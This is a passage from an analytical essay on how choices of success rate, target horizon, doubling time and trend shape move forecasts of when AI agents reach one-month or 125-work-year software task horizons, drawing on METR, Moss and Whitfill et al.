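| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 2 months earlier | 26 months earlier |

The changes to the success rate, the target and the starting horizon each delay the date by a fixed amount, however distant the target is, while the two changes to the trend delay it more for more distant targets. The slower trend starts to cause a longer delay than the 80 percent requirement when the target is about 4.5 doublings away, which for Opus 4.6 means a target of 1.6 work-months.

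For a target of one work-month, the success rate moves the date slightly more than the trend does, but this order reverses with METR's shared slope. Requiring 80 percent success then delays the date by 9 to 10 months, while the slower trend delays it by 13. If the requirement is 95 percent, the success rate still matters more than the trend for this target, even with the shared slope.

The starting horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes is the lowest combined estimate for Opus 4.6 in the March note from METR (2026). It uses only unpublished tasks, adjusts for noise in the human times and caps the success curve at 99.5 percent. Starting from it still delays the date by only five months. Another variation in the note caps all task lengths at eight hours, which lowers recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15 percent and delays the date by less than a month. METR is therefore right that such measurement choices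 matter little, at least at a 50 percent success rate.

In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecast, too, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time moves the date more than his lower target does. On a constant trend, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months. He cut his target from three work-years to one, but would have had to cut it to about a month and a half of work to get the same effect.

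### The doubling time is partly a choice too

The doubling time, treated so far as given by the data, also depends on the start date chosen for the trend. METR's estimates range from 89 days for models since 2024 to 197 days for models since 2019. Switching from the shortest doubling time to the longest moves the one-month date by between 13 and 14 months and the 125-year date by more than four years.

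The statistical error within any one trend moves the date less than the choice of the trend's first year does. METR's confidence interval for the trend since 2023 corresponds to 7 months for a one-month target and about two years for a target of 125 work-years, which is about half the effect of choosing a different first year.

The choice of tasks also affects the dates. METR (2026), the announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". For models since 2023, the new suite shortened the doubling time by about a month, which brings the one-month date forward by 4 months and the 125-year date by 16. The new suite also made individual horizon estimates more precise. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts the date by less than 5 months, down from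 between 8 and 9.

### When several trends fit the past

The doubling time is only one feature of the trend. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's newer data, using the item-response model described earlier. On a linear trend, ability rises steadily and the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic trend lets growth accelerate, and the power law can either accelerate or slow down. The saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well when Moss scores them on predicting data left out of the fit, but they lead to very different dates:

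| Trend | Success | One month | 125 years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50% | September 2028 | July 2032 | 46 months |
| Exponential | 80%, typical task | February 2029 | December 2032 | 46 months |
| Exponential | 80%, random task | October 2030 | August 2034 | 46 months |
| Power law | 50% | January 2028 | June 2030 | 29 months |
| Power law | 80%, typical task | April 2028 | September 2030 | 29 months |
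| Power law | 80%, random task | June 2029 | September 2031 | 27 months |
| Quadratic | 50% | November 2027 | December 2029 | 25 months |
| Quadratic | 80%, typical task | February 2028 | February 2030 | 24 months |
| Quadratic | 80%, random task | January 2029 | December 2030 | 23 months |

The saturating trend is missing because it almost never reaches either target.

On the exponential trend, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, raising the target horizon from one month to 125 years delays the milestone by nearly four years. Requiring 80 percent success on typical tasks adds five months, and requiring it on random tasks (marginal success) adds about two years. These delays are the same for both targets. The two-year estimate is probably too high, because Moss's marginal horizons look too short compared with those of METR and of Nguyen and Fithian.

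Replacing the exponential trend with the quadratic one moves the one-month date 10 months earlier and the 125-year date 31 months earlier. The definition of success can therefore move the one-month date more than the shape of the trend does, but the shape has a larger effect on the 125-year date than even the strictest definition.

More data of the same kind may not settle the shape of the trend soon. Kwa commented that METR has measurements back to 2019, and guessed that only an exponential or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period. Moss then added the older data, and the shapes still fit about equally well. Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it.

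The uncertainty within each trend shape is also large for distant targets. The 95 percent interval for the 125-year target runs from June 2031 to October 2033 on the exponential trend, and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic one. Moss warns that these intervals are too narrow because the model treats METR's human times as exact.

Moss's exponential date for one-month tasks, September 2028, is 16 months later than the baseline date of May 2027. More than half of the difference seems to come from the length of a month, which the post does not define. If it were a work-month of 167 hours, the exponential trend would put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in December 2025. That is too short, because in Moss's model, what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, released the month before, had a typical horizon of around 110 minutes even at 80% success. A calendar month of 730 hours implies a 50% horizon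 of about three and a half hours, which fits much better. Converting the target to a work-month moves Moss's date to about December 2027. Most of the remaining difference comes from the starting point, since Moss's trend line would be at about 5 hours in February 2026, when METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

### How acceleration shrinks the gap between targets

In Moss's table the gap between the two targets is much smaller on the accelerating trends, because the extra doublings come last and are the fastest. If the first doubling takes D and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the wait for n doublings is

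```
wait = D · (1 − r^n)/(1 − r)
```

For the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 and a first doubling of four months, this gives:

| Each doubling takes | Wait for one work-month | Wait for 125 work-years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 11 months | 19 months | 8 months |
| 10% less | 13 months | 31 months | 18 months |
| 5% less | 14 months | 42 months | 28 months |
| The same time | 15 months | 57 months | 42 months |
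| 10% more | 17 months | 117 months | 100 months |

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, AI would go from the one-work-month target to the 125-work-year target in 18 months instead of 42. It would reach the longer target in September 2028, earlier than it would reach a one-year target at 80 percent success if the doubling time stayed constant.

The success rate also matters less. With the same acceleration, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 delays the date by eight months for one-month tasks, between five and six months for one-year tasks, and less than three months for tasks of 125 work-years. The effect of the initial doubling time shrinks less. Starting at seven months per doubling instead of four still delays the 125-work-year date by 23 months, because it lengthens every later doubling in proportion.

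A forecaster who expects strong acceleration can therefore be vague about a distant target, but has to justify the acceleration. For a target of 125 work-years, assuming a 10 percent speed-up rather than constant doubling makes the date 26 months earlier, about twice the delay from requiring 80 percent success.

Kwa and colleagues think AI will probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the time from there to a one-month horizon. They also note that slowly accelerating growth looks almost the same as exponential growth at first, so a good exponential fit to past data cannot rule out acceleration. But the recent fast growth might have come from a one-time gain as companies began training models to act as agents, and it could slow once the easiest improvements run out.

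### When growth slows instead

A slowdown has the opposite effect, because the last doublings are then the slowest. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason why this might happen. In their model, an AI's horizon depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. Since horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

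```
future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) · future compute growth
```

If growth in computing power falls by half, so does the growth rate of the horizon, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

They applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. This moves the date for one-month tasks at 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033, and the date at 80 percent success seven years later than on the simple trend. The slowdown therefore widens the gap between the two dates by about three years, because more of the growth needed at 50 percent happens before it begins.

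The direct evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only the computing power changes. The horizon rose roughly in a straight line with computing power on a logarithmic scale, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. If that levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon, for example, would come seven years late instead of two.

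The forecast also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development much without more computing power, and people who expect acceleration dispute this. Its dates are based on a seven-month doubling time. If horizons double every four months instead, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50 percent success in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only milestones with stricter success rates or longer tasks.

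Whether the trend speeds up or slows down, doubling the target delays the date by however long a doubling takes once the horizon reaches the original target. On a constant trend, that delay is always D. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the next doubling after one work-month takes 2.7 months, and the next one after 125 work-years takes less than one month. If each takes 10 percent longer, those two doublings take nearly 6 months and nearly 16 months.

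Counting doublings also assumes that each one is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time should continue for tasks beyond METR's current limit of 30 hours. Difficulty is already flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a range of almost four doublings. If there were a similar stretch between 30 hours and 125 work-years, AI would cross it with little extra ability, and the date for the 125-year target could come up to 16 months earlier with a four-month doubling time. A steep stretch would delay that date. This problem affects a one-month target less, because it is less than three doublings beyond the longest task in the suite, while a 125-year target is 13 doublings beyond it.

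### What to state beside a date

"One-month AI in May 2027" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the date. A usable version would be "AI will reach 50 percent success on self-contained software tasks of one work-month (167 hours) in May 2027 if horizons keep doubling every four months from the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February 2026." It should also include the source of the 12-hour estimate, which is Time Horizon 1.1 and METR's log-logistic curve with a separate slope for each model.

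With these details, a reader who disagrees with one choice can work out a new date. Raising the target to six work-months adds 2.6 doublings, which at four months each moves the date to March 2028. If the target stays the same but horizons double every five months, each of the 3.8 remaining doublings takes one month longer, and the date moves to September 2027. For 80 percent success, the reader also needs the ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. That ratio depends on the curve's slope, so a forecast at any success rate other than 50 percent should include the curve and slope it uses.

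Forecasts need to define the unit of the target horizon, even when it seems obvious. Moss doesn't define "month", and this ambiguity can move the date by nine months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. That is nearly twice the shift from raising the success threshold from 50 to 80 percent on typical tasks. The version of the task suite also matters, so METR labels its horizons as 1.0 or 1.1. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 percent from version 1.0 to 1.1, which moves the date by two and a half months at four months per doubling.

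If the trend isn't exponential, the forecaster should give both the current doubling time and the one expected when the horizon reaches the target. Readers need the second to estimate how much a longer target or a stricter success rate would delay the date. The forecaster should also list the choices that the error range covers. METR's two-year interval fairly summarizes the sampling error in a one-month, 50 percent forecast on an exponential trend, but it would be far too narrow for someone who was also unsure whether the right target was a month or a year.
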